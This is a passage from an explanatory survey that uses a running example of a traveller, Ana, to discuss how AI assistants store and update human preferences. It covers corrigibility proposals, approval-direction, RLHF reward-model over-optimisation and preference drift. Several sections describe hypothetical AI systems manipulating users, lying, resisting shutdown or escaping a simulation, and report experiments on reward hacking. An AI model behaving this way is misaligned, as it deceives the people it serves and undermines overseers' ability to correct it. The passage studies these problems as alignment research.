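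Scoring whole futures also gives the assistant a reason on Monday to influence what Ana does on Tuesday. If she firmly wants on Monday not to waver, and the assistant predicts that she will, it scores a ticket she can't change above a flexible one at the same price. So the rule removes the reward for making Ana easy to please, but it doesn't make the assistant neutral about what she will want later. Whether Ana's wishes on Monday should bind her on Tuesday is a separate question about authority.

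Demski's alternative is to serve the wishes that the person had when they switched the system on, so U_0 permanently replaces U_t. This assistant's goal never changes, so it doesn't conflict with its own later versions. It also differs from a frozen copy, because it can go on learning what Ana wanted on the day she activated it. If it misread her then, an old email could still correct it. But it no longer changes course because her wishes have changed. Demski notes that such a system might manipulate Ana's later self, or stop her from shutting it down, to serve her earlier wishes. If it works correctly, it will do so only where her earlier self would have endorsed it. That doesn't protect Ana if the system has misunderstood her earlier self, because she can't easily correct it.

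Both designs assume that the assistant can't influence the chosen version of Ana. Demski points out that time travel would break this assumption, and he describes a related case that doesn't involve time travel. An AI tries to do whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. It can't simulate the society, so it reasons about what people there would conclude. It works out that they would build a simulation of the real world, with a copy of the AI inside, and that the copy could escape and take over their deliberations. The AI could then make the society's verdict easy to satisfy by controlling the copy's decision. Demski prefers to have the AI ignore any effect its choices have on its estimate of its own goal. A reader suggested much the same solution for time travel, in which the AI infers the person's values from the present state of the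 world and holds them constant while predicting what each action would do.

Another proposal, which Demski tentatively credits to Armstrong, is to delete every manipulative pathway from the AI's model before it plans. The AI would then plan as though its words couldn't sway the person it serves. It is hard to decide which pathways are manipulative, and Demski also worries that the resulting plans may make no sense in the real world. Suppose the AI must not manipulate its creator Sally, and Ben is in the room with her. The AI would plan for Ben to be convinced and Sally to be unmoved, even though they hear the same words and are equally persuadable.

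### Approval of each action

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that a machine should choose its actions based on a person's judgment of them rather than on the person's underlying wishes. An *approval-directed* agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, he wrote the rule as maximising V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider a a good action upon reflection. A full definition would need to specify who "the operator" is and what "upon reflection" involves.

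Demski reads this as an attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one. The human becomes the evaluation box, and the agent uses its best prediction of that box to rate each action. Ana has not yet heard the case for changing planes, so she would give a low rating to "talk Ana out of caring about her back", and the agent would reject Plan B before trying it.

An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer would think good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepts this limit. The agent acts only when an action looks good to both it and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits its performance. In return, he expects mistakes to be mild. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will act carelessly and someone will notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the error. Christiano also likes that the design fixes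 little in advance, since the agent can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if the overseer approves.

The ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rated an unnecessary detour 0.999, the detour's expected rating would be about 0.999 and the agent would take it.

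A search for the highest predicted rating will also find the overseer's blind spots. If Ana would approve of a complicated booking only because she misread the terms, an agent that maximises her approval has a reason to choose it. A critic of such designs said the agent's planning was tuned to attack its own grader. Christiano had seen the danger, and suggested that approval should also govern the agent's internal steps. Ana would disapprove of a search for terms she is likely to misread, so the agent wouldn't do it. This is harder to build, because there is much more data about what leads to what than about which steps of reasoning people approve of. Christiano's later work put more weight on strengthening the overseer. A person starts by supervising a system weaker than themselves, and the two then improve together, with AI helping the person judge each new version.

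### Following instructions and checking

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, builds on what people already ask of assistants. He proposes that the central goal of an artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, should be to do what its principal says, as the principal meant it, and to check with the principal before acting. The system would learn what people tend to mean by their words without trying to work out what they want deep down.

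Herd compares a system that follows current wishes to a good employee. Even if the employee is certain that the boss wants a holiday, they ask before arranging a month's cover. If told to increase sales of one product, they don't do it by taking customers from another. If told to set up a European division, they bring back several plans for the boss to choose from before spending the budget. Similarly, Ana's assistant would tell her the flight and price it had found before paying.

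For this approach to work, the goal has to cover what the principal has said, what they would say now and what they will say later. Herd thought the approach would suit a period in which AI improved gradually, over months or years, because the principal could then question the system and re-engineer it when the answers looked wrong. But checking helps only a principal who wants to know the answer. A reader of the essay doubted that an instruction to tell the truth would help people much if they preferred not to hear unwelcome things.

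In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thought developers were even more likely to rely on instruction-following than he had previously believed, and that it would be harder to get right. His main new worry was that current training rewards a system for fulfilling the last instruction it received. A system whose top priority is to fetch coffee will fail if someone gives it a different goal on the way or switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent both. In effect, the system acts on a stored model of the principal that is a few minutes old, and new instructions interfere with its goal.

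Herd would fix this by making the system value the next instruction above the current one. But the system can't follow its next instruction if it has been shut down, so it now has a reason to avoid shutdown. He would therefore add ranked standing orders: first shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the latest one. He calls this a clumsy hack, but one developers might well try, since current language models handle ranked goals fairly well.

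Developers train models to follow instructions, but also to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and these aims can conflict. Herd expects memory to make the outcome harder to foresee, because a system that reasons about how to reconcile its goals and remembers its conclusions has in effect changed those goals. A system trained above all to comply may also obey anyone who gets past its defences, and checking with the principal does not help if someone else is giving the orders.

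### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that these conflicts between goals are the root cause of the problem. A *corrigible* system lets the people responsible for it correct, modify or shut it down, and does not work against their efforts to do so. Developers usually hope to add corrigibility to a system that also has other aims. In *0. CAST* (2024), the overview of his proposal, Harms argues that this is probably a mistake and that corrigibility should be the single target of training. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a model whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it.

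Suppose Ana's assistant cares about her recovery and also about deferring to her. If she asks it to book a flight that it expects will hurt her back, its concern for her recovery gives it a reason to stall or falsely tell her that the flight is full. An assistant built on Harms's plan has no such separate concern. It tells her what it predicts, because she can't direct it well without knowing, and then books what she chooses. On Harms's account, a purely corrigible system carries out requests because doing so is part of being corrigible, though some readers worried that it would do nothing.

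Harms treats obedience, openness, caution and willingness to be modified as consequences of one fairly simple idea, that of a tool that regards itself as flawed and helps its principal to fix it. The simplicity matters to his argument because a training process has less to get exactly right than it would with the whole of human values. One early reader found the definition too loose, closer to "we'll know it when we see it" than to a list of testable properties. Harms answered with worked examples and an attempt at a formal measure. Later, after conversations with Wentworth, the researcher Jeremy Gillen and others, he wrote that certain parts of the proposal seemed bad or at least in need of a serious update. He kept the central claim that balancing corrigibility against other goals risks losing corrigibility.

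Herd thinks Harms's target is probably better than his own, because it avoids the problems of the last instruction and of mixed aims. It still leaves open who the principal is and what happens when the principal gives foolish or malicious orders. He also doubts that developers will adopt it, since they would have to give up a training recipe they already use. A commenter on the proposal suggested another way to get deference without making it a goal. If AI work consists of small bounded tasks, as Drexler recommends, no single system has much reason to resist correction. The commenter saw a hint of this in software written by teams of Claude instances that each do something fairly simple, but expected people to be tempted by less bounded goals.

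### Whether imperfect deference corrects itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, doubts that training can produce reliable deference. He grants that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he thinks a system is unlikely to find that core from human-labelled examples, because deference is an "unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". A planner with almost any goal does better if nobody redirects it, so deference conflicts with the other traits that make it a good planner. A participant in the same discussion compared the task to training a model that excels at mathematics but believes 51 is a prime number. Since 51 is 3 times 17, the model's other knowledge would repeatedly contradict that belief. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* presents this difficulty as one source of MIRI's confidence that alignment is hard.

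Harms's plan meets part of this objection. If the system has no other final goal, deference doesn't conflict with one. But some people also use "anti-natural" to mean that even the simplest exact description of deference is complicated, and having a single goal doesn't shorten that description. This is one reason readers of the proposal disagreed about whether corrigibility had become an engineering problem or still needed a theoretical breakthrough. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that his own approach doesn't depend on deference generalizing from a few labelled examples to new situations. He asks how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task.

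Christiano also proposed that corrigibility has a *basin of attraction*, meaning that a system that starts out roughly corrigible would become more so. An assistant that only roughly understands Ana's wishes can still tell that she would prefer one that understands them better, so it helps her improve it or build a more faithful successor.

Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025) describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. Corrigibility matters because a system without it generally has an incentive to interfere with this process. On this description, the engineers make the corrections, and they can correct only the faults they find and understand. Herd had earlier counted a broad basin among the advantages of instruction-following, but he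 wrote in reply to Gillen that there isn't much of a basin. He still expected useful help from a system of roughly human ability that believed it was aligned, but only until it noticed that it wasn't.

Others defended the basin even for a system whose idea of corrigibility is slightly wrong. Such a system might notice that it could serve its principal better with more resources, but it wouldn't seize them, because it would see that doing so isn't corrigible even by its own flawed standard. Its caution keeps it out of the extreme situations where a small error in the standard would matter most. Another commenter compared the basin to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. They can replace its software as often as they like, and even change the programming language it accepts, but if they upload a version that doesn't listen for new messages, they can no longer repair it.

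The probe makes it easier to see which errors the optimists can handle. If Ana's assistant takes "direct" to include flights that stop without a change of planes, she can correct it and it will learn. If it has learned to take orders from whoever is logged in to her account, a thief can correct it and Ana may not be able to, and its caution will preserve that mistake. Christiano made a similar distinction when someone suggested that the only broad basin was for systems that seem corrigible until they get a chance to rebel. He answered that a system waiting for its chance was never in the basin. A basin protects against gradual decay, so that only a distinct failure can push a system out, and training would still have to prevent such failures by other means.

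Another critic told a story about how such a failure might begin unnoticed. A deferential AI comes to care about a second person and privately resolves to go on helping its principal, except in the unlikely event that the principal tries to hurt that person. The AI stops being corrigible as soon as it makes this exception, even if the exception never applies. Ana's AI might similarly resolve to follow all her orders except those that would injure her back, and years of ordinary bookings might not reveal it. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story about a humanlike machine, and said the original argument for the basin seemed to be one too.

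Harms and Gillen discussed this disagreement in *AI Corrigibility Debate*. Harms thinks a focus on corrigibility is the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it, though he would prefer that nobody tried to build it yet. Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make such a system behave better on an early enough try. Experiments could bring their views closer, at least about present models. But when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the proposal, and the notes to the interview list no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.

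## Making a stored model and optimising it

Nobody had tested Harms's proposal, but developers have tested the usual way of training an assistant many times. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* that predicts those choices, and train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a stored model in the same sense as Û_s, but it usually combines many people's choices, so Ana's own wishes may have little influence on it.

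### From choices to scores

Suppose Ana sees two flights, A and B, and picks one. Most reward models assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry rule:

> P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

Here r is the score of each flight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

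The developer doesn't know r, so they fit an estimate, r̂, that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. *UMM-RM* (2025) writes out the standard quantity to minimise, which is the average of this over all recorded choices:

> −log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) )

If Ana picks A over B three times out of four, the best-fitting gap is 1.1. If she picks A every time, as she did with the cheapest fares, a wider gap always fits slightly better, so her choices don't determine how wide it should be.

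Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted models of this kind to individual people. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. One of the models scored each patient by a weighted sum of these features, so it represented a participant's moral judgments with eight weights. A reward model for language also scores the options, but it uses a neural network with millions or billions of parameters instead of eight weights.

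The next step trains the assistant. Its *policy* π gives the probability of each answer it might produce, and π_0 is the policy it started with:

> choose the policy π that maximises E( r̂(answer) ) − λ · KL(π, π_0)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r̂/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. With λ = 1, a gap of 1.1 in r̂ between two answers triples the odds of the higher-scoring one. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies those odds by about 60,000.

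Developers add the penalty because they can trust the reward model only on answers like those it was trained on. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Either way, the people whose choices were used to train r̂ take no part in this step.

### Three places to keep a copy

A separate reward model can be used beyond the project it came from. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training assistants, takes prompts from one public dataset, collects no new preferences, and scores the assistant's answers with a reward model that someone else had already trained.

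Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the assistant's own probabilities, making each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. The preferences are then stored only in the assistant's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. RLHF stores them in both the reward model and the weights. If the developer later corrects the reward model, the assistant will behave as before until someone retrains it.

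The third place is an assistant's memory, as text notes such as "prefers cheap flights".

| Place | Time of writing | Who can read or edit it | Cost of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Before the assistant's training | The developer can test it on any answer and refit it; users rarely see it | New comparisons, a new fit and another training run for the assistant |
| The assistant's weights | During training | Nobody can read them as a list of preferences; whoever holds them can retrain them | More training, which may also change other behaviour |
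| Text notes | During use | The assistant, and the user if the product shows them | One sentence, though the assistant may still act on the old note |

Even finding out whether a correction works can take a lot of computing. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say a training run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so teams test most edits on short runs or not at all. To use less computing, they draw about 16 answers per prompt from the current assistant and score them with the old and new reward models. If longer answers gain more from the edit than shorter ones, they predict that training will make answers longer. In their main experiment, on a small model, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which their forecasts agreed across starting points.

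Notes are by far the easiest to correct, although the weights still determine how the assistant interprets them. An assistant can also optimise too hard for what a note says. If it searches thousands of itineraries for the best match to "prefers cheap flights", it may choose a 31-hour journey for Ana that includes a night on an airport floor.

### Why a small error grows

That itinerary is an example of *over-optimisation*, pursuing an imperfect measure so hard that the thing it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. To see how this starts, suppose a flight's true value to Ana, V, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The stored model's error, X, is independent of V and follows the same distribution. The assistant sees only the score V + X and picks the highest-scoring of 100 flights.

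On average, the winner scores about 3.5 but is truly worth about 1.8. It won partly because Ana would like it and partly because the model overrated it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case:

> expected true value = score × Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) )

With equal variances, half of any high score is error. If the assistant searches 10,000 flights instead of 100, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. The overestimate grows with the search, even though the model is just as accurate as before. Ana still gains from the extra search, but by less than the winning score rises.

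Ana might gain nothing if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a few fares in every thousand appear in the wrong currency and look almost free. The highest-scoring flight is then probably one of these, and no better for her than a flight picked at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the true value V and the error X are independent, and the tail of X is heavy enough compared with that of V, then as the minimum accepted score rises, the expected true value of the accepted options approaches the average of all options.

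The divergence penalty doesn't rule this out. A policy could behave normally except for one answer in a million that the reward model scores ten million points too high. That answer alone would add 10 to the average score. When errors have heavy tails, such answers are common enough in the starting model that making them slightly more common adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Kwa and his coauthors checked two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, while greatly increasing divergence. Their theory shows that if errors have light tails and are independent of true value, weakening the divergence penalty allows ever larger true gains. But they think that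 errors in practice probably aren't independent, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

For true value to fall as the score rises, the model has to become less accurate as the assistant changes. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall. Gao and his coauthors give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy goes on adding words past the point where they help. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains more generally that a model that is accurate on average over its comparisons can still fail, because optimisation favours the answers it scores far too highly, including answers that hardly occurred in the data. Ana never had to turn down a 31-hour journey, so nothing in the record of her choices would show the assistant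 that it should avoid one.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring this on people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the person. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the large model, treating its scores as the truth. They used both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

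The proxy's score kept rising, but the true score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the true score:

> best-of-n: d(α − βd)
>
> reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The number α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly errors reduce them. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team fitted this curve to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In this setup, the divergence penalty acted like stopping the training early, leaving the assistant at an earlier point on the same curve without raising the peak, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

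DPO leaves out the reward model but still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

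Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that true gains rise slowly with more data. They treated a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over this 500-fold increase in data. The gain grows slowly in their theory because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as M grows. The theory also implies that the divergence a developer allows should grow only in proportion to log M. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and did not test whether the law holds for human labels or for full policy training.

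A strict limit on divergence can also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks with a faulty grader. Without a penalty, the model exploited the fault in up to 49.8% of cases. A stronger divergence penalty reduced this, but mostly because the model learned little of use, and its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. A more selective penalty on answers that the starting model would rarely give in its default persona reduced the cheating and kept the gains in accuracy.

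Some frozen copies keep working. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen model that judged whether solutions were correct provided the only reward for training on mathematics. In the runs that remained stable, its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones showed no significant decline over 310 training steps. But mathematical correctness is a much narrower target than what someone wants from a trip, and it doesn't change.

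### Refreshing the copy during training

If the reward model becomes unreliable as the assistant moves away from the original data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the assistant's latest answers and fit the model again. Gao and his coauthors predicted how much this would help. If α and β stay the same in every round, and the assistant covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, the final true score rises by:

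> β · d · log k

If this prediction is right, refreshing recovers some of what the assistant loses in unfamiliar cases, but going from four rounds to eight adds only half as much as going from one to four. Refreshing doesn't remove ordinary noise, like that in the calculation about 100 flights. α already includes that noise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested refreshing the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for the person labelled the pairs of answers. The team then trained a new reward model on these labels and optimised the policy against it. The first-round policy's true score fell below zero once divergence passed about 200. When the team restarted the policy from the original model in every round, the true score in the fourth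 round stayed positive even at high divergence.

Part of the benefit came from more data, because the best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far. But a version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

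The results were much worse when each round continued from the previous policy. In one such version, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round used a new reward model. So correcting the reward model may not correct an assistant that has already learned to exploit the old one.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) refreshed the model much more often. They compared a reward model fitted once, one refitted after every 25,600 choices, and one updated after every 64. Each trained a 9-billion-parameter assistant, and a larger model simulated the human choices. Both refreshed versions clearly beat the fixed one. The best system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the fixed version's performance with 200,000. But it also collected choices on the pairs of answers where its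 predictions were least certain, so refreshing alone didn't produce the whole tenfold reduction. The study's claim of a 1,000-fold reduction at a million choices is an extrapolation. Earlier continuously updated systems improved for a while and then collapsed, which the team prevented by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

Replacing the reward model partway through training can also help if the new one is better. Wang and colleagues replaced a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons with models trained on 20,000 or 80,000. All three replacements narrowed the gap between the proxy's score and the true score, though they were better trained but no more up to date. Answers still grew longer and more heavily formatted. The team then tested smaller, controlled edits to the original model. The edits that narrowed the gap most after 30 steps tended to do worst by step 200,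 so a short trial could have led a developer to choose the wrong one.

A repaired model may also be reliable only up to the amount of optimisation used during the repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct faulty reward functions, then trained new policies on them from scratch. The repaired functions generally still worked, but in a simulation of glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair.

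In most of these experiments, an unchanging model stood in for the person, so old comparisons never went out of date. Refreshing the reward model therefore corrected errors about fixed preferences, which is easier than keeping up with someone whose preferences change. Some methods refresh the reward model without collecting new feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy would be likely to produce. In Ana's case, this could make the model more accurate about the flights her assistant now proposes, but every comparison would still date from before her injury.

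## How a stored model goes out of date

A record of Ana's preferences can give good answers for two years and then a bad one. Her back injury is one of several possible reasons, each of which calls for a different correction to the record.

| Reason | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Her circumstances changed | An injured back makes changing planes painful | Suspend the entry, since it may apply again once she recovers |
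| Her values changed | She comes to care more about emissions than price | Replace the entry |
| Her original answer was noise | She chose a 6 a.m. flight because she misread the time | Delete the entry, since she never had this preference |
| Her preference held only in another context | She wants the cheapest fare when she travels alone, but not with her elderly father | Keep the entry and add the condition |

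Some errors, such as a misread time or a missing condition, are in the stored model from the start, so they aren't staleness. But the assistant may not discover them until a booking goes wrong, and by then they look much like information that has gone out of date.

An assistant can infer very little from one new booking about why a person chose differently. If Ana picks a direct flight after two years of connections, she may have hurt her back, come to value her time more, clicked the wrong button or invited her father along. The assistant would be right to permanently replace its stored entry "prefers cheap flights" only if her values had changed.

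*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of how to tell real changes of preference from corrupted memories, also sorts changes by their timing. An abrupt change replaces a preference in a single event, while a gradual one takes three to five events. A recurring change alternates between two preferences. In a context switch, both preferences hold at once, each in a different area of life. An assistant that always trusts the latest evidence will handle abrupt changes, but it will keep overwriting preferences that depend on context.

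### A simple model of decay

Suppose Ana either prefers an aisle seat or a window seat, and each month there is a probability p that she switches. The assistant recorded her preference correctly at the start and never updates it. Let q_k be the probability that the record is right after k months. It will be right next month if it is right now and she doesn't switch, or if it is wrong now and she switches back:

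> q_(k+1) = (1 − p) · q_k + p · (1 − q_k)

Subtracting ½ from both sides shows that the record's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p every month. Since the record starts out right, this gives:

> q_k = ½ (1 + (1 − 2p)^k)

With p = 0.03, the record is right with probability 74% after one year and 61% after two. The 3% monthly rate is illustrative, and the results depend heavily on it. At 1% a month, the record would still be right 81% of the time after two years, and at 10% it would be little better than chance after one year.

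About 4 of the 74 percentage points come from cases in which Ana changed her mind and then changed it back. Changing back is less likely when there are more than two options. If she had five and was equally likely to switch to any of the other four, the record would be right 71% of the time after one year and 52% after two, and would eventually fall towards 20%.

A whole profile goes out of date faster than any one entry. If a profile contains ten preferences, each with two options and an independent 3% chance of switching each month, the chance that all ten are right after a year is about 5%. Most bookings use only a few preferences, so outdated profiles are a bigger problem for an assistant that plans entire trips.

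The weakest assumption is that p is constant. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for learning preferences when only some of them change, describes endless drift at a steady rate as unrealistic. People's preferences change quickly when their lives change or they discover something new, and then settle. In one of the paper's simulations, 75% of users changed their preferences over the first three of ten rounds and then kept the new ones. A system that spent the early rounds exploring what users wanted finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose what looked best at the time.

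Preferences also differ in how often they change. Suppose half of Ana's never change and each of the others has a 6% chance of switching every month, so the average is still 3%. A record of her preferences would then be 80% correct after one year and 76% after two, compared with 74% and 61% if they all switched at the 3% rate. All the errors would be in the half that changes, where the record would be little better than a guess by the end of the second year.

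The age of an entry is a poor guide to whether it is still true. A two-year-old note about Ana's lifelong fear of flying may be safer to use than a note from last month, when she had just moved house and was trying out new routines.

### Asking people the same question again

The decay formula assumes that the record was right to begin with. Checking this requires asking people the same question more than once, as Keswani and colleagues did in their study of kidney allocation. Each session showed six pairs of patients twice, with the patients and their features in random order to keep people from recognising the repeats. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other pairs were closer trade-offs, some with four features on each side.

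Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and a full set took just over eight days. On average, participants went against their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

These figures don't show that anyone's values changed. Suppose a person has a settled view but carelessly answers against it 10% of the time. Two of their answers to the same question will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). And if views changed at 3% a month, fewer than 1% would change in eight days. Unless moral views about kidneys change much faster than that, most of the inconsistency came from something other than changed views.

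A record based on one such answer has a 10% chance of being wrong on the first day. In the decay model, this lowers its accuracy after a year from 74% to 69%.

People were less consistent on pairs that their other choices suggested they would find difficult, and when they took more features into account. They were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer. Thinking carefully about a close decision can therefore lead people to change their answers, so an assistant shouldn't assume that an inconsistent person is inattentive.

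To look for changes in how people decided, the team fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. They then gave pairs of these models 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often they agreed, after allowing for chance:

> model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, the stability is 0.6. A stability of 1 means they always agree.

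Lasting change produces more disagreement between sessions as the gap between them grows, whereas steady noise produces as much after two days as after eight. Agreement fell only weakly with time (correlation −0.12). This is evidence that some people's way of deciding changed, although tiredness or practice over repeated sessions could also have caused the fall.

The team divided participants at the median on both measures:

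| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the features they considered most important |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Also simplified, but began with a more complex approach |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
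| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights substantially |

These differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. Neural networks that were each trained on one person's data had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models in every group.

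The 16-point gap doesn't measure how out of date the models were, because people who answer partly at random are hard to predict even with a model fitted that morning. Each session's model is also fitted to only 60 choices, so random answers make the fitted weights vary between sessions, which can look like changes in values. Better evidence comes from models trained on one session and tested on later ones. Among people unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly as the test session got further from the training session for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions. For models trained on the second, the rise narrowly missed significance. The rise was smaller in the other groups.

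The cause of a change can be uncertain even when the evidence of the change is clear. Many participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a designer might prefer their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices, which would make the later answers better. People who kept using many features might still have been forming a view, or might have thought a decision about a kidney deserved that much attention.

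These explanations call for different training methods. Giving recent choices more weight helps if people's views have developed, but makes the model worse if they were getting tired. Methods designed to ignore noise can miss a real change in view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that systems also need to collect people's reasons. Whether a genuine change should always override the earlier view is a separate question. Their study lasted days and asked members of the public about hypothetical patients, so it can't show how a doctor's judgments change over years.

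### Whether assistants notice a change

An assistant that talks to Ana can learn from what she says as well as from her choices. She might ask it to find a physiotherapist and mention that she can hardly lift a bag. She hasn't mentioned flights, but a thoughtful human assistant would stop booking her tight connections.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether AI models make this kind of inference. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they ask how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball. The later message doesn't contradict the earlier one, but cycling is no longer a sensible suggestion for the commute.

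The test contains 400 scenarios, which a language model generated and human experts reviewed. In each scenario, the two relevant conversations are part of a history of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), mostly about unrelated subjects. In half the scenarios, the new evidence concerns the same fact as the old, as when a user in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the others, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

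Each scenario has three test questions:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds: does the user still cycle to work?
- A question with a false premise assumes that it does: since the user cycles every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- An ordinary request mentions neither fact: can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

The following scores are averages over the two kinds of scenario:

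| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 3.8% | 31% | 31.3% |
| LightMem, memory software using GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best among the existing models. A prototype memory system the team built around GPT-4o-mini reached 68%, mainly because it decided whether old entries were still true each time new evidence arrived.

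The false-premise results are the most worrying for stored models. Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when someone asked about it directly, but accepted the same fact when a question assumed it. People who have forgotten what they told an assistant, or who haven't thought through how an injury affects their plans, will often ask questions with outdated assumptions. If Ana asks for "the usual kind of flight", the assistant may need to point out that her usual flights involve running between gates, which her injury could make difficult.

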